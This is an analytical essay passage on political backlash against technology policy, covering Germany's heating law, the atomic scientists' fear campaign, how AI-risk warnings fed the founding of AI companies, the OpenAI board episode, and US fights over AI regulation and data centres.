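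Heat pump sales then fell by 46 per cent in 2024. Sales of all heating systems fell by the same proportion, so heat pumps kept their 27 per cent share of the market. People often cite the fall as proof that the row put Germans off heat pumps, but if it had put them off heat pumps in particular, that share should have dropped.

The manufacturers' association, BDH (2026), largely blames political uncertainty for the slump in the whole market. The economy ministry similarly told parliament in June 2026 that the old rules had unsettled owners and held back investment (Bundesregierung, 2026). Both had an interest in saying so, since the association wanted stable rules and the ministry wanted to replace the law. Uncertainty may well have contributed to the slump, but sales would have fallen after the rush anyway, because anyone who had brought a boiler purchase forward to 2023 didn't need one in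 2024 or 2025.

By 2025 heat pumps had caught up with oil and gas boilers. The 65 per cent rule can't have contributed much directly, because it did not yet apply to most existing homes. Generous subsidies are a more likely cause, and BDH attributes a further rise of 34 per cent in early 2026 to stable subsidies.

### What happened to party support

Support for the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) rose during 2023, and commentators linked the rise to the heating law, as IamExpat's *Three-quarters of Germans are dissatisfied with the coalition* reported. National polls can't show whether the law contributed to the rise. All three governing parties had begun losing support in 2022, before the leak, when energy prices were soaring.

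Kistinger and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect on the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, held a month after it passed. To estimate the share of homes in each small area that would face high costs, they multiplied the shares that were owner-occupied, built before 1979 and heated with fossil fuels. For example, shares of 60, 70 and 80 per cent give an estimate of about 34 per cent. They then compared towns with high and low estimates. The energy crisis had hit the same kinds of homes, so they used Lower Saxony as a control because it had voted in October 2022, after prices peaked but before the leak.

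At the average level of exposure, the law raised the conservatives' vote by about 6.5 percentage points and the AfD's by 2.4, and lowered the governing parties' by 2.9. The AfD result is the most robust. It stayed about the same when the researchers allowed for each state's own swing between elections, while the conservatives' gain shrank to 1.5 points and the governing parties' loss was no longer statistically significant. The researchers consider these smaller figures a lower bound, because the adjustment probably removes part of the law's effect.

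The study found no significant loss for the Greens, whose minister had written the draft. Many Green voters probably agreed with the draft's aims. The method only compares places with each other, so it can't detect anger that spread evenly across the country.

Some of the anger spread beyond the people who faced the cost. *Not in My Basement* (Bechtel, Blossey and Michel, 2026) surveyed 2,377 Germans in the winter of 2024–25, over a year after the law passed. A third owned a home with fossil heating, but 46 per cent said the law affected their household's finances. The gap was much wider among AfD voters (37 and 60 per cent) than among the conservatives (43 and 46 per cent).

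Nearly 40 per cent of those who felt affected by the law said it meant higher heating bills, and only about 20 per cent mentioned the cost of a new system. Many may have blamed the law for the energy crisis, or expected it to raise prices later. The researchers think AfD voters mostly took their view of the law from their party, but the survey can't rule out that people backed the AfD because they felt the law would hurt them.

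Aside from objections about money, 22 per cent of homeowners with fossil heating complained without prompting that the government was interfering in private decisions. Across the whole sample, people who made this complaint rated the law at least a point lower on an 11-point scale than people who didn't, even among supporters of the same party.

### What has replaced the law

The conservatives promised to repeal the law and won the 2025 election. Their coalition with the Social Democrats replaced it with the Building Modernisation Act in July 2026. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gebäudeenergiegesetzes* (Bundestag, 2026), says that the 2023 rules caused some uncertainty and that some of them proved too complex.

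The 65 per cent rule is gone, and owners may install gas and oil boilers again. From 2029, at least 10 per cent of the fuel those boilers burn must be climate-friendly, rising to 15 per cent in 2030, 30 per cent in 2035 and 60 per cent in 2040, according to tab's *Gebäudemodernisierungsgesetz im Bundesgesetzblatt veröffentlicht* (2026). DATEV's *Bundesregierung zum neuen Gebäudemodernisierungsgesetz* reports that subsidies continue, with more for low-income households. A separate law on green gas is due by 1 December 2026.

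Much of the cost now comes later, so buyers may overlook it. inSüdthüringen's *Heizungsgesetz* reports warnings that new gas boilers could become a "cost trap" as carbon prices, network charges and biogas raise bills. Critics across the political spectrum doubt that there will be enough biogas. Environmental groups are expected to sue, arguing that the law makes Germany's climate targets harder to reach.

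The 2023 law clearly suffered a backlash, but it is harder to say whether Germany ended up with a weaker policy than if nobody had tried. Owners of new gas boilers now face fuel requirements that did not exist before 2023, and the subsidies remain. The new rules for oil may be weaker than the old ones, since a 2020 law would have restricted new oil boilers from 2026. The extra boilers from 2023 also count against the attempt.

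### Cost, consultation and refusal

The two cases differ most in who bore the cost. German homeowners faced bills of tens of thousands of euros, whereas European shoppers paid nothing extra for GM soya but rejected it because they saw a possible risk and no benefit. The cost of refusing mattered too. Supermarkets could easily replace GM ingredients, but livestock farmers kept buying GM soya because other feed would have cost much more.

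Neither public had much say beforehand. EU officials consulted scientists and national governments about the soybeans, and Britain held a national debate on GM crops only in 2003, seven years after the first shipments. German voters could have read about the 65 per cent rule in the coalition agreement, but they learned about the 2024 deadline from a leak. Earlier consultation might have helped in both cases, but there is no way to tell because it didn't happen in any similar case.

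The evidence that choice mattered is stronger. British shoppers bought GM tomato purée when it was labelled and they could choose a non-GM tin instead, but turned against GM food after it appeared unlabelled in products they already ate. German building owners could avoid a heat pump by repairing their old boiler or, in some places, by connecting to a network that piped in heat from a central plant. But anyone who wanted a new gas or oil boiler had a reason to buy it before the rule took effect, and the jump in sales in 2023 suggests many did. In 2025, when most owners could still choose gas and knew what subsidy they would get, they bought as many heat pumps as oil and gas boilers combined.

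## Can warnings and pressure campaigns strengthen what they oppose?

Monsanto's advertisements failed to persuade the British to accept GM food. People who want to restrain a technology also rely on persuasion, usually by warning of danger, and some try to change a company from the inside. A warning doesn't force anyone to do anything, so opponents have no rule to fight. But people who believe the warning may conclude that they should build the technology themselves before someone worse does.

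### The atomic scientists' campaign of fear

After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many of the scientists who had built them set out to prevent an arms race. According to a summary of Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), they formed a federation and warned that nobody could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that there was no effective defence against it, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. They wanted international control, and in March 1946 a group of government advisers, guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a world authority that would own the materials and plants needed to make bombs.

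The scientists used fear deliberately. The historian Paul Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, describes a magazine article by the chemist Harold Urey that began "I write this to frighten you", and a radio programme in which troops sealed off the ruins of Chicago. One group's office manager advised a speaker to "scare them a little". Some objected at the time. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted to talk more about the promise of cooperation, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fear "an unreliable ally".

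Boyer argues that the campaign's main effect was probably to increase support for stockpiling nuclear weapons. In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly backed him. Boyer's strongest evidence comes from Eugene Rabinowitch, a prominent figure in the campaign, who wrote in 1951 that it had left Americans "half-educated" because they had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that diplomacy offered the best way out.

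Warnings can plausibly strengthen what they oppose. Someone who believes that an atomic war would destroy Chicago can support international control or want America to have more bombs than anyone else. Once international control looked impossible, the same fear became a reason to build bombs.

But the scientists' campaign didn't make international control of the bomb impossible. Soviet archival documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before the scientists' warnings could have frightened anyone. Truman's negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He had added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted a ban on the bomb before any inspections, while the United States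 refused to give up its bombs until controls were working. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* concludes that neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months.

Baruch's manner may have made the negotiations harder. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that he treated the slightest suggested change to the plan as an outrage and gave the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, three days to agree to it. A more tactful negotiator would probably have failed too, since Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Neither government was pursuing what the scientists wanted. According to History News Network, the American version of international control rested on an implicit American monopoly.

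That leaves Boyer's narrower claim that the campaign made Americans more willing to accept a larger arsenal. This may be true, but he has no comparison that could show it, such as polls from towns the scientists' speakers visited and similar towns they didn't. People were already afraid after Hiroshima, before the campaign began, and the Soviet bomb would have frightened them anyway. Boyer himself lists Soviet policy and anti-communist hysteria among the reasons the scientists lost their influence.

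Fear has also helped campaigners get what they wanted. In the 1950s scientists warned that nuclear tests were putting radioactive strontium into milk and children's teeth. Boyer credits the resulting alarm with a crucial role in the 1963 treaty that moved American, Soviet and British tests underground. People could see how the danger reached their kitchens, and governments could remove it by stopping one activity. Twenty years later, campaigners who wanted to freeze the size of nuclear arsenals were less successful. Public fear of nuclear war was high, and President Reagan proposed a shield against missiles, nicknamed Star Wars, offering frightened voters a new military programme instead of a freeze.

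These episodes don't fit the definition of backlash very well. Americans who supported the hydrogen bomb believed the scientists' warning rather than resisting it, but they drew a different conclusion from it.

Scientists who advised the government from inside may have helped the arms race in another way. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), the historian Benjamin Wilson argues that an elite group of arms control advisers ended up protecting existing arrangements and closing off more radical change.

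### How fear of AI helped to create AI companies

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger that machines much more intelligent than people could escape human control. Elon Musk recommended it that August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

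Three months later Altman sent Musk an email that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". That December he, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory that would try to benefit humanity as a whole. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that Bostrom's book partly motivated OpenAI's founding.

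Founders of other laboratories had similar worries. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis had met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference organised by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees worried about safety left to found Anthropic. The company said in 2023 that it wanted to study the most capable models, which meant building them, because some dangers might appear only in those models.

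In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Altman was partly needling a critic, so the post is poor evidence of how much difference Yudkowsky made. But Altman knew first-hand why he started OpenAI, and he called Yudkowsky critical to that decision.

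If the warnings helped to create these companies, that was a side effect rather than a backlash, because a backlash requires people to resist a steering attempt and the founders agreed that AI was dangerous. Campaigners can sometimes soften a backlash by making concessions to their opponents, but they would have had nothing to concede to Altman in 2015. They would have needed to consider what an ambitious reader with access to money would do after being convinced.

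It is harder to say whether the warnings sped up AI overall. Large models would almost certainly have arrived without OpenAI, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. But the public might have gotten access to them later. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had a chatbot it was reluctant to release, and Anthropic had trained a version of its model, Claude, by the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. Even if the warnings did speed up AI, the worried founders also hired safety researchers whom a different set of leading companies might not have employed. The founders had other motives too, including ambition, scientific curiosity and distrust of Google, and might have started an AI company without the warnings.

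### The pause letter and the accelerationists

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company in Nevada about two weeks before the letter was published.

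No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. It attracted a lot of press coverage, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low afterwards, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the news in August 2025 about suicides linked to chatbots. Politicians became more interested in extreme risks during 2023, and the British government held a summit on AI safety that November. Bostrom thought this happened mainly because people had seen for themselves how quickly the models were improving. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the letter all appeared within four months, so nobody can say with much confidence how much the letter added.

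The letter did not start the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement, though its critics sometimes blame it for doing so. Two of e/acc's founders, writing under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord, set out the movement's principles online in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT and the letter. They opposed effective altruism, and the name e/acc is a play on it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has funded much of the work on AI safety, so wider talk of AI risk may have helped to provoke e/acc.

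The letter may still have helped e/acc grow. The investor Marc Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023 and listed both of e/acc's pseudonymous founders among its patron saints. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the manifesto with texts by an institute that warns of extinction and by a research group that studies AI's present harms. It finds that Andreessen presents optimism as a moral duty, regulation as an obstacle to progress, and critics as "Luddites" or "communists".

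Some of this reads like a reply to the warnings, as Ngo would expect, but Andreessen also had money in AI companies and had argued for years for building more and regulating less. Comparing texts can't separate these causes. Records of how fast the movement gained followers just before and just after the letter would be more useful, although the launch of GPT-4 eight days before the letter would make even that comparison harder to interpret.

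### The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders had tried to build restraint into the organisation. By 2023 investors had put billions of dollars into its commercial arm, but a non-profit board still controlled that arm and had a duty to humanity rather than to shareholders. The board could dismiss the chief executive at any time.

Four of OpenAI's six directors (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, soon offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he deeply regretted his part in the decision.

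Altman was chief executive again within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Sutskever quit the company the following May. Only D'Angelo, of the four, kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

It isn't clear that this was a failed attempt to slow AI down, though people often describe it that way. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the dispute was partly about whether the board could supervise him at all, which it had to do before it could steer the company.

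The removal therefore fits the test for backlash only if it counts as a steering attempt. The other conditions are easier to meet, since the directors' decision provoked the revolt and they lost most of their influence as a result. The employees rebelled for several reasons, including loyalty to Altman, the lack of any explanation, and the threat his removal posed to a planned sale of their shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion.

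The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the company's value lay largely in its staff and its access to Microsoft's computers, and both could go elsewhere. A fuller explanation might have kept some employees on the board's side, but it probably would not have persuaded many of those who were worried about their shares.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think talk of extinction helps AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products already do, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes their editorial.

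The critics' claim can be tested, at least for individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

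The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, ratings of the immediate harms should have dropped. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Final experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
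| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons, and it disappeared in the larger final experiment, where no change was significant after the correction. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, they could have expected three or four to look significant by chance even if none were true. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

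The experiments tested the effect of reading five headlines once, which is very different from hearing about extinction for years. They also can't show what happens to institutions. A ministry with ten specialists has to decide what each of them works on, even if members of the public can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The critics may be right about those, but they would need evidence from budgets and agendas rather than from public opinion.

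### Disruptive protest and violence

Campaigners who think warnings aren't enough may turn to protest, and experiments suggest that extreme protest often reduces support for a movement. In 2020 the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and colleagues reported six experiments in which people learned about protests over causes such as animal rights, abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked roads or vandalised property than when they protested more mildly. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself. They tended to see the extreme actions as immoral and to identify less with the people who took them.

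Extreme protest can still help more moderate groups in the same movement. In two experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson and colleagues found that people supported a moderate group more when another group in its movement used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. A British survey found a similar pattern after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity. This evidence is weaker than the experiments because the survey had no comparison group of people who never heard about the disruption.

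Violence seems more likely to backfire. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that white voters who lived near peaceful protests moved towards the Democrats, while those near violent ones moved towards the Republicans. To check that the violence caused the shift, he used rainfall in the days after Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968, which kept people indoors in some places and not in others.

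Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that he had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and was said to be carrying a list of other AI executives' names and addresses. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house. The two reportedly had no connection to the 20-year-old, and police later released them while the investigation continued.

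The man had reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years in the public chat room of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. Other people in AI safety also quickly condemned the attack, while some social media users with no obvious link to the field cheered it.

A group isn't responsible for what a member does later just because that member wrote in its public chat room. Believing that AI is dangerous also explains little about who turns violent. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and almost none of them have attacked anybody. Transformer adds that decades of warnings about climate change haven't led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised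 people.

Some safety groups had already tried to distance themselves from violent language. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks into his job as director of public engagement, after clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

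### Could alarm go too far?

In November 2023 Bostrom told UnHerd that he had begun to worry about a "permafrost", the opposite of the problem in his book. AI would become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything positive about it, and the world would never develop it. He still thought this unlikely, but less so than a year earlier. He also thought that people should become slightly more worried about AI, but no more than that.

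Part of his reasoning concerned the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Suppose advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI each carry a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone. If AI comes last, humanity has to survive all three, so the total risk is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

If AI comes first and, once safely built, protects people from the other two, the total risk is only 10 per cent. But people would then have less time to learn how to build AI safely, as Bostrom acknowledged. If that raised AI's own risk above 27.1 per cent, putting it first would be the worse choice. The calculation is a strong argument against never building AI, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to wait ten years.

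The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* used Bostrom's remarks against people who warn about AI, arguing that fear had already held back nuclear power and genetic engineering. Europe's thirty-year rejection of GM crops shows that a stigma can last, but farmers in the Americas kept planting them throughout, which shows how hard a worldwide rejection would be. A permanent freeze on advanced AI would require every country capable of building it to refuse indefinitely, and nothing like that has happened since Bostrom spoke.

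Others think the greater danger is too little public pressure. For years, many AI safety advocates preferred to talk privately to researchers and officials, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race. OpenAI's example makes that fear look reasonable, but the race has started, so avoiding publicity can no longer prevent it. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape them.

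Extinction is probably a poor subject for mobilising those groups. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly picked the most and least persuasive from sets of four. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. The method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them would get people to protest or vote. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, although they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last.

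Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects that a movement built on such concerns could stop campaigning about extinction entirely. A ban on new data centres might attract supporters without making the models any safer. He also fears that a badly run popular movement could damage what he considers the field's main strengths, its expert credibility and the public's mild support for regulation.

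The 1963 test ban treaty is evidence for both sides. Fear of contaminated milk helped produce an agreement that a general fear of nuclear war had not. But once testing moved underground, public activism faded, and the superpowers kept building bombs.

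## Who has mobilised against whom over AI rules in the United States?

The fight over AI rules in the United States has gone through several rounds since 2023. First, the federal government and California tried to regulate the largest models, and technology companies and Republicans opposed them. The industry's allies then tried to stop states from regulating AI at all, which drew in opponents who had taken no part in the earlier fights. By the 2026 elections both sides had their own political committees, and voters in dozens of towns were blocking data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Some of these rounds would probably have happened even without the one before, so they may not all be backlash.

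### Biden's executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Companies had to notify the government if they used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, more than any known model had used by then. They also had to share the results of their safety tests and explain how they protected the model from theft. Nobody needed permission to train or release a model. The order also gave federal agencies many smaller tasks, such as preventing discrimination by automated systems.

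That December, Donald Trump promised to cancel the order, and the Republican Party repeated the promise in its 2024 platform. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office.

Republicans clearly disliked the order, but Trump revoked 77 of Biden's other orders and memoranda on the same day, so he might well have revoked this one whatever it required. The evidence that Biden's policies angered investors is somewhat better. In July 2024 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz funds many AI start-ups, announced they would support Trump. They complained about Biden's approach to AI, but also about his treatment of cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealised gains.

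The revocation ended the duty to report, but Trump's administration kept the AI Safety Institute that Biden's had set up to test models. It renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety".

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

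- write a safety plan before training, publish a version of it and follow it
- be able to shut the model down completely
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents within 72 hours, and protect employees who disclosed problems.

The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

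Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress. Their most serious argument was that companies would stop publishing model weights rather than risk blame for what strangers did with them. Wiener responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and by making anyone who spent more than $10 million altering a model responsible for the result. The original developer kept some responsibility for cheaper alterations.

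Opponents also argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and that Congress should deal with risks to the whole country. Some warned that AI companies would leave California, but moving their head offices would not have exempted them from the bill, which applied to anyone who did business in the state.

Wiener dropped a planned new regulator and some criminal penalties from the bill. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

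Newsom objected that the bill didn't cover smaller models, which could be just as dangerous, and that its rules didn't depend on whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. Taken literally, these objections support a broader law, which the companies didn't want. He signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month, so he wasn't against regulating AI in general. Lobbying probably influenced him, but nobody outside his office can say how much.

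The backlash against SB 1047 was mainly elite-led. The companies were responding to this particular bill, and there is little sign that the public turned against it. Polls for groups that favoured the bill found large majorities for it. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce found more opponents than supporters, but its question said the bill threatened start-ups with enormous fines. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill and were responding to how the questions were worded.

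A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law on the same subject. California ended up with more regulation of large models than it had before Wiener began pushing for it, though less than he had wanted.

### The Senate votes 99 to 1

Other states were writing AI laws too. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that legislators introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for technology companies. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Overriding state laws with a federal rule in this way is called preemption.

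SB 1047 probably made companies keener on preemption, because it had shown them that one state could come close to regulating every large AI developer in the country. But the hundreds of other bills were reason enough to want it.

The proposed ban turned new people against the industry. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to it. The governors had no obvious sympathy for SB 1047, but they didn't want to lose their own powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against using AI to copy a musician's voice. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

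This is the clearest backlash in the sequence, because these opponents mobilised against this specific proposal within weeks and defeated it. But fewer senators objected to the ban than voted to remove it. Ted Cruz, who had championed it, also voted for removal once he knew he had lost.

### Two rival networks

In August 2025, a month after that vote, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who want light regulation and a single national rule. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors.

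The timing suggests that the defeat in the Senate prompted the launch, but the donors also had a successful model to copy in Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into the 2024 congressional races and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 where they spent at least $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz were among Fairshake's biggest donors, and one of its advisers became a strategist for Leading the Future. The donors might have set up an AI version even if the Senate had passed the ban.

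Leading the Future also copied Fairshake's approach to advertising. In Texas it praised a Republican candidate as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs, and its strategy allowed for ads that didn't mention AI.

Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules, followed within months. Two former congressmen run it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Carson told the Los Angeles Times that "Leading the Future was the forcing function". He had an interest in making his own group sound defensive, but the order of events supports his account. Anthropic had opposed preemption before either network existed, so Leading the Future probably better explains why its opponents formed a super PAC than why they cared about the issue.

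Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First in early 2026. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the company gave millions to a non-profit linked to the network on condition that none of the money went towards elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. A gift with that condition can still help a campaign, because it pays for things that other donors would otherwise have had to fund.

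The two networks therefore reflect a split within the AI industry, rather than one between the industry and its critics. People from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers, are funding opposite sides of an argument about how to regulate both companies.

### Preemption without Congress

After losing in the Senate, the Trump administration looked for other ways to stop state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, such as Colorado's.

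Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute.

Lawsuits may have helped weaken Colorado's AI rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many important requirements for safety and testing. The lawsuits can't be the only reason for the replacement, because the governor had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already delayed it once.

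In Utah the White House opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill evidently didn't ruin his standing with Republicans, though the result doesn't prove that voters were punishing the White House, since a local primary can depend on many things.

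### Alex Bores's primary

The two networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for large AI developers. He ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the federal immigration agency ICE, although one of Palantir's founders was a donor to Leading the Future. Bores said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE.

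According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In June 2026, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one, so it would be wrong to attribute his defeat to industry money. The industry also gained little on policy, because the winner favoured regulation too. It may have hoped to frighten other politicians. Months before the primary, a lobbyist for stricter rules told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were scared of facing another Fairshake.

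The attack also hurt Leading the Future. According to a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit, an Indian business outlet, OpenAI employees objected strongly after the race and Brockman then backed out of a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had announced $140 million in commitments but spent far less.

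A third group, Guardrails Alliance, had launched in June. Its stated mission was to counter groups such as Leading the Future, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Like Public First, Guardrails Alliance itself named what had provoked it.

### Towns against data centres

Most people who fought data centres were not taking a side on preemption. Technology companies wanted to build quickly, and Trump encouraged them because he wanted to make America the "AI capital of the world". Like Ontario's push for wind turbines, this attempt to advance a technology put the burden on people who lived nearby.

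Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans. Sixty-five per cent opposed building data centres in their community, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, and 10 per cent utility bills. Thirteen per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. People who oppose data centres because of noise and water use may have no opinion on whether AI developers should hire safety auditors.

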